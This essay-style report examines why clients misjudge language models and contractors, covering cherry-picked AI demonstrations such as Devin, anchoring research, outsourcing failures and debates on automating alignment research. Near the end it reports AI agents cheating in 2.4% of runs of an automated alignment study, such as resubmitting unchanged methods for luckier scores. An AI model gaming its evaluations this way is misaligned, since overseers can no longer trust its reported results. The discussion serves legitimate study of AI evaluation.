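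People also have uneven abilities, but they often know their weaknesses and compensate for them. An analyst who is careless with numbers can ask a colleague to check the spreadsheet. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a student who procrastinates, gets a D in the middle of term and then works harder. The paper argues that current models are much worse at this, even with tools and feedback, and that people's intuitions about how a model's behaviour carries over between tasks are therefore badly wrong.

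If models could accurately predict which tasks they would fail, clients would not have to guess. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict, before trying, whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks. All of them overestimated their success rate, although most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. The test covered only models answering without extended reasoning.

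### Whether users are learning the pattern

Rambachan, one of Vafa's co-authors, suggested in MIT's article that people may get better at predicting how models will perform by using them more. The delegation experiment gives this some support, because most participants had found the best split after 60 tasks with immediate feedback. Clients learn more slowly in everyday use because they often get no such feedback.

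*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) suggests that people still have trouble judging when AI is worth using. It found that they overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks and use it more often than they predict. When participants had to think of another word for "enjoy", 54% used AI, though almost nobody in the study said they would. More than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Predicted and actual use differed significantly on 8 of 12 easy tasks but only 3 of 12 difficult ones. Participants were mostly wasting effort rather than making mistakes, so the finding is only indirect evidence of whether people know where models fail.

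Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate participants in psychology experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's in one experiment, even experts may expect them to match in related experiments, as they would expect of a real participant.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses also changes when developers release a new model. An owner who has learned that a model is bad at currency conversions may keep checking them long after a newer version has stopped making mistakes, and may not notice that the newer version has started to misread tables. A contractor's strengths and weaknesses usually change more gradually.

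## How do demonstrations and publicity raise expectations?

Many people see a language model succeed in a video or news story before they give it any work. Even a genuine success may be a poor guide to how the model will do on the next job, because somebody chose which success to show. Seeing it can also influence people's later judgements, much as the first number people see influences their estimates.

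### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped on 10, and 45% when it stopped on 65. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the first number and adjust too little.

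In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a project known as Many Labs, researchers retested 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people. Anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. People first asked whether more than 100 babies are born in the United States each day estimated 3,200 on average, while those first asked whether the number was below 50,000 estimated 26,700.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 results and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, someone who saw a high anchor will give a higher estimate than someone who saw a low one about 72% of the time. The effect seems to be weaker, or absent, when the number is random or when people have a financial incentive to be accurate, so the wheel of fortune may be an unusually favourable example. According to Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring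 Bites the Dust* (2021), later tests failed to support the claim that people are swayed even by unrelated numbers that happen to be in view.

A seller's claim that a model cuts research time by 80% is relevant to the purchase, so a client should give it some weight. But the seller chose the figure, and the client may adjust too little for that. Most demonstrations contain no figure, so research on first impressions fits the client's situation better than research on how figures influence judgment.

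### First impressions of AI systems

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used an AI video search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a set of rules. The tool recognised some ingredients well and others badly. Everyone checked the same rules, but half began with the rules that showed the tool's strengths and half with the rules that exposed its weaknesses.

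Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it did well. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Showing students how the tool had reached its answers did not remove the effect.

Expertise also affects how much people trust a system. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 116 people an image classifier that named insects and spiders correctly 47.5% of the time. People who had studied entomology trusted it much less if its mistakes came first. If its correct answers came first, they lowered their trust as the mistakes appeared. Novices kept trusting it in either order, because they could not recognise most of the mistakes. The owner of the food company is closer to the novices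 when reading about Polish retail.

A larger study found much smaller effects. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, had 713 people correct boxes that a supposed AI had drawn around faces in blurred photographs. In the first experiment, the AI was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some people and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order slightly affected how far people accepted misplaced boxes on the hardest images, but not how much they said they trusted the AI. In a second experiment, people believed developers had updated the AI between two sessions, and its earlier performance had no detectable effect on how far they agreed with it afterwards.

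These participants could often see where the face was, which may be why first impressions mattered so little. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people can't easily check. Participants answered questions about physics, logic and probability, discussed some of them with a language model, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of wrong answers did not make the model less persuasive.

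Reliance was also high from the first conversations and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants seem to have had high expectations before the experiment began.

High expectations of AI can be hard to lower with words alone. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told people that an AI would adapt the display during a letter-recognition task, though no AI was present. People expected to do better with the supposed AI even when told it would make them worse. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people who believed that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them still thought afterwards that it had helped, though they had solved the puzzles no better.

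In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit models with more mental abilities, such as having intentions. The machine video made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

### One success out of how many?

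A demonstration can mislead even a viewer with no psychological bias. Suppose an agent completes one job in five, and the jobs are independent. The chance that it fails ten in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a company that records ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one success to show. Even an agent that completes one job in twenty has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

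A client can learn little from such a video if the company chose it from several attempts. Suppose the client thinks the agent is equally likely to be good, completing 80% of these jobs, or poor, completing 20%. If the client picks a job in advance and the agent completes it, the chance that the agent is good rises from 50% to 80%. If the company tried ten jobs and shows one success, the chance rises only to 53%, because a poor agent would probably also have completed at least one of the ten.

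Contractors also choose which work to show. A freelance analyst puts her five best reports in her portfolio and leaves out the one that a client refused to pay for. But it isn't practical for her to write 50 reports to get one good sample, whereas a software company can run an agent 50 times overnight and show the best result. A prospective client can also call one of her past clients and ask what went wrong, whether the report was late, and whether they would hire her again. For an agent, the prospective client can get similar information by asking how many jobs it attempted and who chose them.

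### The Devin demonstration

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that writes software. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), the company's chief executive called Devin "a tireless, skilled teammate" and invited readers to "hire" it. Wu wrote that the company had given Devin real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and that "it could do those too". A video showed one of these jobs, which involved running a computer vision model.

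The announcement also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of SWE-bench, a set of real problems from public software projects. This was a big improvement on the previous best of 1.96%, but Devin still failed about six problems in seven.

The two claims spread together and sometimes merged. A news report that Slashdot shared said the start-up had demonstrated that Devin could handle Upwork projects. *Breakthrough in AI agents* includes an AI-written summary that wrongly presents the 13.8% from SWE-bench as a success rate for jobs on Upwork.

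A month later Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original job post. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* describes what he and others found. The client had asked for detailed instructions for running existing models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition had given Devin only the first sentence of the post and told it to figure out the rest, so it never received the actual request. Devin found and fixed an error, but in a file it had created itself. It worked for many hours, while Brown did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes. Someone also seemed to have found the job by searching for "road damage", which suggests that Cognition had looked for a suitable one.

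In Futurism's *Blame Devin*, Brown calls what the software did "kind of impressive", but says the company lied when it claimed that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work. A freelancer who delivered code instead of the requested instructions would probably not have been paid either.

Cognition later made more modest claims. According to AI Directory, Wu told TechCrunch that Devin should help programmers do more work, not replace them. In May 2025 Cognition announced that Devin would report how confident it was of completing a task.

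*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports how the research company Answer.AI tested Devin on 20 of its own tasks. Devin first copied data from a note-taking program into a spreadsheet, and did it well. It then built a tool for tracking the positions of planets, following instructions a team member sent from his phone. The team was excited and began to give it more tasks. By the end of the month, Devin had succeeded at 3 tasks and failed at 14, with 3 inconclusive.

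With the same 15% chance of success on every task, Devin would have completed both of the first two only about once in 44 tries. The early tasks were probably easier, although the team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Devin also spent more than a day on a task that turned out to be impossible, and invented features that the hosting service did not have. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

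Another independent test gave similar results. For *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI spent $212 trying Devin on ten tasks. It fully completed the simplest one and partly completed another. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer complains that Devin still fails when a task becomes slightly more complex, but compares it to having three to five interns and pays $500 a month to use it on personal projects. An agent that often fails can be worth paying for if its user can quickly see which attempts to keep.

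Agents have improved a great deal since then. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 test grades AI-written changes on whether the people in charge of a project would accept them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Turing Post reports that Cognition puts its own annualised revenue at over $1 billion, including revenue from another product that it bought. Many customers evidently find such agents useful, though one success still doesn't guarantee another.

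### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Some spectacular feats clearly happened. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, so nobody has to take the company's word that it is correct.

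Results like this can change what even experts expect. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers that autumn. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

A client can reasonably conclude that AI is capable of long, original reasoning and does more than repeat its training material. The client can conclude much less about how well it would write a report on oat milk. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they used 880,000 hours in total, or about 490 years of an analyst's working time. Smaller efforts can be expensive too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model working with one researcher found a serious weakness in a proposed digital signature standard, which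 took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

The ease of checking matters even more. Suppose a model produces a correct proof one time in five. With ten attempts and a program that recognises correct proofs, a mathematician has an 89% chance of getting one. The same odds make a selected demonstration misleading, but here they help the user, who needs only one correct proof and can safely discard the failures. If the model writes ten market reports and two are good, an owner who cannot tell them apart has only a 20% chance of picking a good one.

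A mathematical problem also comes with a complete brief, so the agents did not need to find out unstated details, such as whether a client's lorries were refrigerated. They may also have had expert help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. The proofs are therefore most relevant to clients with similar jobs, such as programming from a clear specification with thorough automatic tests.

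### Promises, money and the fear of falling behind

Sellers have reasons to promise a lot to investors as well as customers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* points out that Cognition launched Devin just as it announced $21 million in new funding.

Sociologists who study expectations treat such promises as a normal part of how technologies develop. In the 1990s Harro van Lente described a cycle in which developers promise what a technology will do, the promise attracts money and allies, and it then becomes a target the developers have to meet. This cycle can inflate expectations even when every forecast is honest, because if funders choose the boldest forecasts, the public will mostly hear from optimists.

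Investors can respond strongly to a promise, as they did during the dot-com boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares of companies that changed to internet-style names gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online.

Buyers also feel pressure. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM sells AI and advice about it, and the question was not only about AI.

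Managers may also gain from following a fashion that doesn't improve their company's results. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, examined large American companies that the press associated with popular management techniques such as quality programmes and teams. These companies performed no better financially than others, but they were more admired and paid their chief executives more. A manager could likewise buy an AI agent for appearances, without expecting much from it. But few managers will tell their board that, so the staff who have to use the agent may hear only the seller's promises.

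## Why does hiring contractors so often disappoint the client?

Contracted projects fail outright less often than many people think, but very expensive failures are more common than most clients plan for. Much of the disappointment arises even when contractors are honest and competent, because clients have to choose a contractor, agree a price and write the brief without knowing everything that matters.

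### How often contracted work fails

*Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* (Jørgensen) analysed 785,325 software jobs from vWorker, a website where clients hired freelancers and small firms between 2001 and 2012. A job counted as a failure if the two sides started it but then cancelled it, or if the client rated the work 3 out of 10 or lower. 14% of jobs failed, and about four in five of those were cancellations. The jobs were small, averaging $146.

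Other definitions of failure give very different rates. In earlier surveys that Jørgensen cites, between 9% and 11.5% of software projects were cancelled. One of those surveys also counted completed projects that scored badly on most of five measures, such as user satisfaction and budget, which raised its failure rate from 11.5% to 26%. Rates are typically 50 to 80% in reports that count every late, over-budget or incomplete project as a failure, even one that delivers a useful program a week late.

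The vWorker figure probably misses some disappointment. Clients who gave an 8 or 9 sometimes wrote quite unhappy comments, and others seem to have left no rating rather than a bad one. But some cancellations were probably sensible, and a client could repost a failed job and hire somebody else.

Jørgensen also looked for predictors of failure that were known at the start of a job. The table shows how each one changed the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) when the other recorded facts stayed the same.

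| Known at the start | Odds of failure multiplied by | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Client and freelancer had worked together before | 0.17 | No earlier job together |
| Freelancer had a low failure rate (under 5%) | 0.51 | A higher failure rate |
| Client had a low failure rate (under 9%) | 0.51 | A higher failure rate |
| Freelancer charged the average bid or more | 0.85 | A bid at least 20% below average |
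| Job cost ten times as much | 1.91 | The cheaper job |
| Freelancer had no ratings yet | 2.26 | High average ratings |

If a job between strangers has a 20% chance of failing, its odds of failure are 0.25. Multiplying by 0.17 gives odds of 0.0425, or a chance of about 4%. Part of this difference exists because clients rehire only the freelancers who did well, so it doesn't prove that familiarity improves the work.

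The client's record predicted failure just as well as the freelancer's did. Jørgensen takes this as a sign that a skilled client matters almost as much as a skilled contractor, though the data do not show what the unsuccessful clients did wrong. They may have written vague briefs, changed their minds or refused acceptable work. Hiring a freelancer in a distant region made no significant difference.

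Even with all these facts, nobody could have confidently predicted which jobs would fail. Jørgensen's statistical model flagged 75% of the failures in a later set of jobs, but only 26% of the jobs it flagged failed, compared with about 5% of the rest.

With large projects, the main danger is a small number of extreme overruns. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that cost $130 million on average. The typical project kept to its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But Flyvbjerg and Budzier, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, found that one project in six cost, on average, three times its budget, a 200% overrun. If the other five had met their budgets exactly, the average overrun would have been 33%, which would not have matched the result of any of the six projects.

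*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) analyzed data on 5,392 projects and concluded that overruns follow a power law, which means extreme overruns are far more common than they would be under a bell curve. A later clarification by Flyvbjerg and colleagues gives counts for the 4,677 projects with cost data. If their measure is actual cost divided by planned cost, as seems likely, 40% went over budget and 11% cost more than twice the plan. These figures do not separate contractors' work from that of clients' own staff, so they measure the risk of large IT projects regardless of who does the work.

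### Choosing without knowing the quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. His main example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to analysts who might write the report on Polish oat milk. Suppose half of them would write a report worth €2,000 to the owner, and the other half one worth €800. The good analysts will not work for less than €1,500, while the poor ones will accept €500.

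An owner who cannot tell good analysts from poor ones should offer no more than the average value, €1,400. The good analysts turn that down, leaving only the poor ones, so the owner should now offer no more than €800. The owner and a good analyst would both have gained from a deal at €1,700, but the owner could not tell which analysts were good.

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can prevent this. On vWorker, clients could see freelancers' ratings and past failures, and did not have to pay for unacceptable work. The market survived, but Jørgensen, in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, found no correlation between freelancers' bids and the quality of their records. Clients could not get a better freelancer simply by paying more, and had to study the records.

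Clients who cared most about price studied freelancers' track records less carefully, or gave them less weight. Jørgensen looked at 111,487 jobs of at least $100 that had attracted two or more bids. The quarter of clients most focused on price hired freelancers who had failed at 14% of their earlier jobs, compared with 11% for the quarter least focused on it. The gap is small, but jobs that went to freelancers with records typical of the first group failed 30% of the time, compared with 22% for the second. Jørgensen argues that people give too much weight to price, which they know exactly, and too little to skill, which they know only roughly.

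The Freelancer.com simulation described earlier is closer to Akerlof's theory. When written proposals carried no information, clients hired the most able freelancers less often.

### Work the client cannot watch

Even a capable contractor may not do what the client would want. Economists call this an agency problem. It can arise when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose effort the principal cannot fully see. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave a well-known account of it in 1976.

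Suppose the owner pays an analyst a fixed €1,500. If she spends 30 hours on the report, she earns €50 an hour, and if she spends 15, she earns €100. The owner will see 20 pages either way. With an hourly rate, she would instead earn more by working slowly. Her conscience and her hope of future work may keep her honest, but neither form of payment rewards her for exactly what the owner wants, a sound decision about Poland.

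Estate agents provide good evidence because they sometimes sell their own homes. In a 2008 study, Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared almost 100,000 house sales in the Chicago area. Agents' own houses stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than similar houses they sold for clients, and sold for 3.7% more. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 more when a client's house sells for another $10,000, so the agent has a financial incentive to recommend a quick sale. The agents' houses may have been better in ways the records didn't show, but the gap was larger where clients had less information of their own.

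Interests can also differ within a contractor's own firm. According to Tech Monitor, Leslie Willcocks, a professor at the London School of Economics, thinks sales staff at outsourcing companies care mainly about winning deals. Their colleagues then have to deliver what the sales staff promised, on terms that may be unrealistic. A client can therefore get poor service even from an honest and capable delivery team.

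### What the contract leaves out

A client can't solve these problems by writing everything into the contract, because nobody can foresee every event, and some of what matters, such as good judgement in a recommendation, is almost impossible to prove to a court. The outcome then depends on who gets to decide what the contract leaves open. Oliver Hart developed this theory with Sanford Grossman and later John Moore.

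If the owner remembers halfway through the job that the company can deliver only chilled goods, the analyst can charge more for the change than it would have cost at the beginning. Before signing, the owner could have chosen among several analysts, but starting again now would mean losing time and perhaps money.

When *Data Analytics on Online Labor Markets* (2017) asked 80 freelancers what makes outsourced data analysis difficult, 36% mentioned communication and 24% mentioned the briefing. One warned that a freelancer who misunderstands the main objective may build the wrong model.

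Much larger clients have had similar trouble. *Information Technology Sourcing Research* (Willcocks, Lacity and Cullen, 2007) reviews 15 years of research on companies that outsourced their IT. Those that handed over more than 80% of their IT budget often had to pay extra for even minor changes and for services they had assumed the contract included. Some found after two or three years that their fixed price was above the market rate.

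Seven of the companies signed loose contracts. These typically required the supplier to do whatever the client's own department had been doing, for 10 to 30% less. All seven contracts turned out disastrously. Two of the clients ended their contracts early and rebuilt their departments, and another threatened to sue. The clients had asked for as much as possible for the fixed price because the supplier was their "partner", and the suppliers had charged for anything the contract did not list.

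Detailed contracts met clients' expectations 75% of the time, although some took 18 months to negotiate. The clients who wrote them also understood their own operations very well, which probably helped in other ways. Even detailed contracts could not protect clients from every surprise. One company outsourced its website in 1995, when the site was only a marketing tool. As online sales and customer service grew in importance, the contract became a hindrance, and the company paid a significant sum to end it and bring the work back in-house.

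### The winner's curse

A client who chooses the lowest bid also tends to hire the contractor that most underestimated the work. Economists now call this kind of problem the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described it in 1971 in auctions for drilling rights, where the winning companies tended to be those that had most overestimated the oil.

Take five contractors bidding for a job that would cost any of them 100. Their estimates are right on average, but individual errors have a standard deviation of 20, so about two in three estimates fall between 80 and 120. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest of five estimates averages 1.16 standard deviations below the true cost, or about 77. A contractor who wins by bidding 77 faces a cost 30% above the price. Adding more bidders makes the problem worse:

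| Number of bidders | Average lowest estimate | True cost above that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 13% |
| 3 | 83 | 20% |
| 5 | 77 | 30% |
| 10 | 69 | 44% |

Contractors who understand this can add a margin. If all five raised their estimates by 30%, the lowest bid would average 100. But if only one contractor adds the margin, that contractor will lose most jobs to the others.

Some low bidders really are more efficient. Jørgensen gives a formula that allows for this:

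expected overrun = (1 − r × s) × (1 − w)

Here r is the correlation between estimated and actual effort, s is the spread of actual effort divided by the spread of estimates, and w is the winning estimate divided by the average estimate. The overrun is a share of the average estimate. In Jørgensen's example, r is 0.6, s is 0.5 and the client accepts a bid at half the average, so the overrun is (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) × 0.5, or 35%. If the average estimate is 100, the winner expects to spend 50 but will spend about 85, which is below average by about 15 rather than 50.

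With a fixed price, the contractor should bear this loss. In practice, a contractor who is losing money has a reason to cut corners wherever the contract is vague. On vWorker, choosing a bid 25% below the average raised the odds of failure by 9% among freelancers with similar records. Since 28% of these jobs failed, that is an increase of only about two percentage points. The effect seems to be stronger in larger jobs. Clients who choose low bids may also be worse clients in other ways, though the result barely changed when Jørgensen allowed for the clients' past failures.

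*The winner's curse in IT outsourcing* (Willcocks, Kern and Van Heck, 2002) applied the idea to much bigger contracts. According to Tech Monitor, Willcocks later gave the example of ITNet, a British supplier that wanted the oil company Esso as a client so badly that it signed an unreasonable contract and made no profit. ITNet seems to have accepted the terms to win a prestigious client, not because it misjudged the cost, so this was not strictly a winner's curse. Other suppliers bid low on purpose and hope to sell extra services later, which can have much the same result for the client. Willcocks advised clients to make sure their suppliers earn a reasonable profit. The advice is plausible, but LogicaCMG, an outsourcing supplier, sponsored the research.

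### What large companies expected and what they changed

In 1989 the camera company Eastman Kodak handed most of its computing to three outside firms, and many other companies considered doing the same. *The Information Systems Outsourcing Bandwagon*, a 1993 article by Mary Lacity and Rudy Hirschheim in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the enthusiasm for outsourcing. Advisers promised executives savings of 10 to 50%. Some compared computing to laundry or food service, and one manager compared it to electricity, saying "you use less, you pay less." The article covers 14 large American companies, and its publisher called their experiences "sobering news".

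According to Willcocks and colleagues, many early clients expected to save 25% by signing ten-year, fixed-price contracts for services they assumed would not change. Many later renegotiated or ended these contracts. In a survey from 2000, 32% of respondents had ended at least one IT outsourcing contract. Of these, 51% changed supplier and 34% brought the work back in-house. The rest eventually returned to their original supplier because switching cost too much.

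Companies responded by making smaller commitments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Value of Selective IT Sourcing* reports that by the mid-1990s they were increasingly outsourcing specific activities for less than five years. Across 85 case studies, Willcocks and colleagues judged 87% of outsourcing decisions successful when contracts lasted three years or less, compared with 38% when they lasted eight years or more. Shorter contracts let clients correct mistakes sooner and gave suppliers a reason to keep performing.

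Clients also learned to test their assumptions. Decisions succeeded 83% of the time when a company let its own staff bid against outside suppliers, versus 42% when it only compared its existing costs with one or two outside bids. The internal bid showed how much the company could save without outsourcing. Many companies also ran pilot projects before giving a supplier more important work, and learned from them how much of their own managers' time outsourcing would take.

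Paying in stages limits the loss in a similar way. If the owner of the food company pays €500 for the section on prices before commissioning the rest, a poor start costs €500 instead of €1,500. The first section also gives the analyst a chance to learn what the owner really wants.

The client still needs someone who can recognise a poor start. Willcocks and colleagues recommend that even a company that outsources nearly all its computing should keep enough expert staff to set requirements, plan the overall system, and choose and monitor suppliers. The client has to keep paying those staff, so it will be disappointed if it counted their whole salaries as savings. Willcocks told Tech Monitor that clients often don't learn these lessons until their third contract.

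These success rates need some caution because the researchers measured success against clients' expectations, so a client could succeed by expecting less. Short contracts also tended to cover work with stable requirements. Other researchers disagree about the advice. One study that Willcocks and colleagues cite found greater savings from long contracts, and another found that outsourcing only part of a company's computing was no more successful than outsourcing nearly all of it.

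### When hiring works

Companies buy most of what they need from others, and much of it arrives as they expected. The food company buys cartons, electricity and lorry repairs, and would probably do a bad job of providing them itself. Even on vWorker, 86% of jobs did not fail by Jørgensen's definition. In a 2001 survey that Willcocks and colleagues describe, clients rated their IT suppliers' overall performance as good and called most of their problems minor. Most of these clients had outsourced stable, familiar work such as help desks and network management.

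Keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee success either. Up to 2001, Willcocks and colleagues counted 76% of decisions to keep nearly all computing in-house as successful, compared with 77% of decisions to outsource part of it. The difficulty of the work therefore probably causes some of the disappointment that clients blame on contractors.

Hiring tends to go well when the two sides have worked together before. On vWorker, only 7% of jobs with a single bidder failed, and the client already knew the freelancer in about three-quarters of these single-bidder jobs. It also helps if the client can describe the work precisely and quickly judge its quality. For example, a company that buys cartons can spot a leak on the first day, return the batch and buy elsewhere.

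The oat milk report has none of these advantages. The owner has never hired the analyst, does not know the Polish market well enough to write a complete brief, and may not learn that a recommendation was bad until the company has spent a year trying to sell there. A reference from a client who acted on one of the analyst's earlier reports would be more useful than one from a client who had only read it.

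## Do the lessons of outsourcing apply to language models?

Many lessons of outsourcing apply to language models, because a client's ignorance causes trouble in both cases. A business owner who doesn't know the Polish market will struggle to brief a model or judge its report, just as they would with a freelance analyst. Other lessons apply less well, because a model can redo its work for almost nothing, and because nobody can sue it or ruin its career, so other people bear the consequences of its mistakes.

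### The client who wanted seven red lines

In a comedy sketch called *The Expert*, a client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, since no more than two lines on a flat sheet can be perpendicular to one another. The client still decides that the job is possible in principle.

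In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2023) argues that people who hand alignment research to AI could end up in this client's position. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, even when they become more capable than people. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Clymer, 2025) describes automating AI safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

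Wentworth first argues that a client who does not understand the work does not know which questions to ask or which requests make sense when briefing an expert. Even an honest expert may then misjudge what the client needs, or the two may wrongly believe they understood each other.

Such a client also cannot tell experts from pretenders. Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic because it includes a real expert. A client who knows nothing could just as easily hire somebody equally ignorant, or somebody who knows better but hides the problems. With a language model, training and prompting take the place of hiring, and people who cannot recognise expert work cannot reliably train a model to produce it.

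Finally, the client may not notice that the work has failed, in which case trying again does not help. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed, and the model produces text that would plausibly follow the question. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds no sign of deception, so their boss trusts the answer. Both the colleague and the boss have mistaken the answer for a forecast. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

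His remedy is for clients to learn the subject. Even partial knowledge should help them notice some failures. A better interface could prevent some mistakes too, but its designer would need to know which mistakes to prevent.

### Is checking easier than doing?

In a review posted under the essay, one reader objects that Wentworth neglects the main hope of people who want to outsource research to AI, which is that understanding a good idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer argues that if this were mostly false, even someone who had fully solved alignment could not convince others, because wrong solutions would look just as good. The reviewer accepts much of the rest of the essay, and warns that a reckless company might ask its own AI for a plan and get a reckless plan.

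Other readers replied that people routinely buy expertise they lack. The head of Apple could not personally design a whole phone, nor the head of Boeing a whole plane, yet both products work. Wentworth answered that hiring experts usually succeeds because the client could have done the work or is buying something fairly standard, and because experts notice one another's mistakes even when clients don't. As an example of failure, he described his uncle in the septic business, who paid for a simple app to keep track of customers and got a mess.

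But another reader pointed out that nobody needs to know programming to see that an app is slow and full of bugs. Wentworth agreed, and said that his uncle had noticed but could not pick out a competent programmer, or afford to pay one after another to build the whole app. Language models have made this second problem much smaller. If each attempt costs a few dollars, the uncle can throw away bad apps until one works. He still won't see faults that don't show on the screen, such as a customer list that anyone on the internet can download.

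Some readers also objected that if people cannot recognise a correct solution to the alignment problem, human research will fail too, because it makes no difference whether a person or an AI proposes the solution. Wentworth replied that people can learn, and can outsource more as they understand more. That is a good reason for the owner of the food company to spend a week reading about Polish retail before commissioning a report, but not to prefer the freelancer's report to the model's.

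### Which work can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge it. Research that tries to improve a number, such as a test score, is the easiest to judge. Ordinary science involves more interpretation, but experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think about the question, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. He is fairly hopeful about automating the first two kinds, and thinks this automated research could help people find better ways to evaluate the third.

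People can also judge work by how it was produced. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory can ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. In Carlsmith's example, an employer's checks catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not bugs the programmer hides on purpose. Those checks are enough if the employer has good evidence that the programmer is honest. Clients often have such evidence about people, but Carlsmith thinks it may be harder to get about AI.

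A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a further difficulty. An expert can usually confirm a gap that a model points out in a paper, but has nothing to confirm if the model reports no gaps. The owner has the same problem with the oat milk report. Looking up each price on a supermarket's website will expose a wrong one, but it will not show that the report left out the largest competitor.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports Carlsmith's optimism about work whose results can be measured numerically. The researchers had agents search for ways to train ten faults, such as flattery and deception, out of small language models, and used existing tests to measure each fault. They also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising their own methods. The agents' best method beat the best human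 idea on all seven faults that people tackled, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Running five agents on each fault for 6.4 hours cost about $128, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the hardware for training the small models. A person working eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could keep trying after seeing results while the people could not revise their ideas, and the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 recorded runs, including attempts to get a luckier score by resubmitting an unchanged method.

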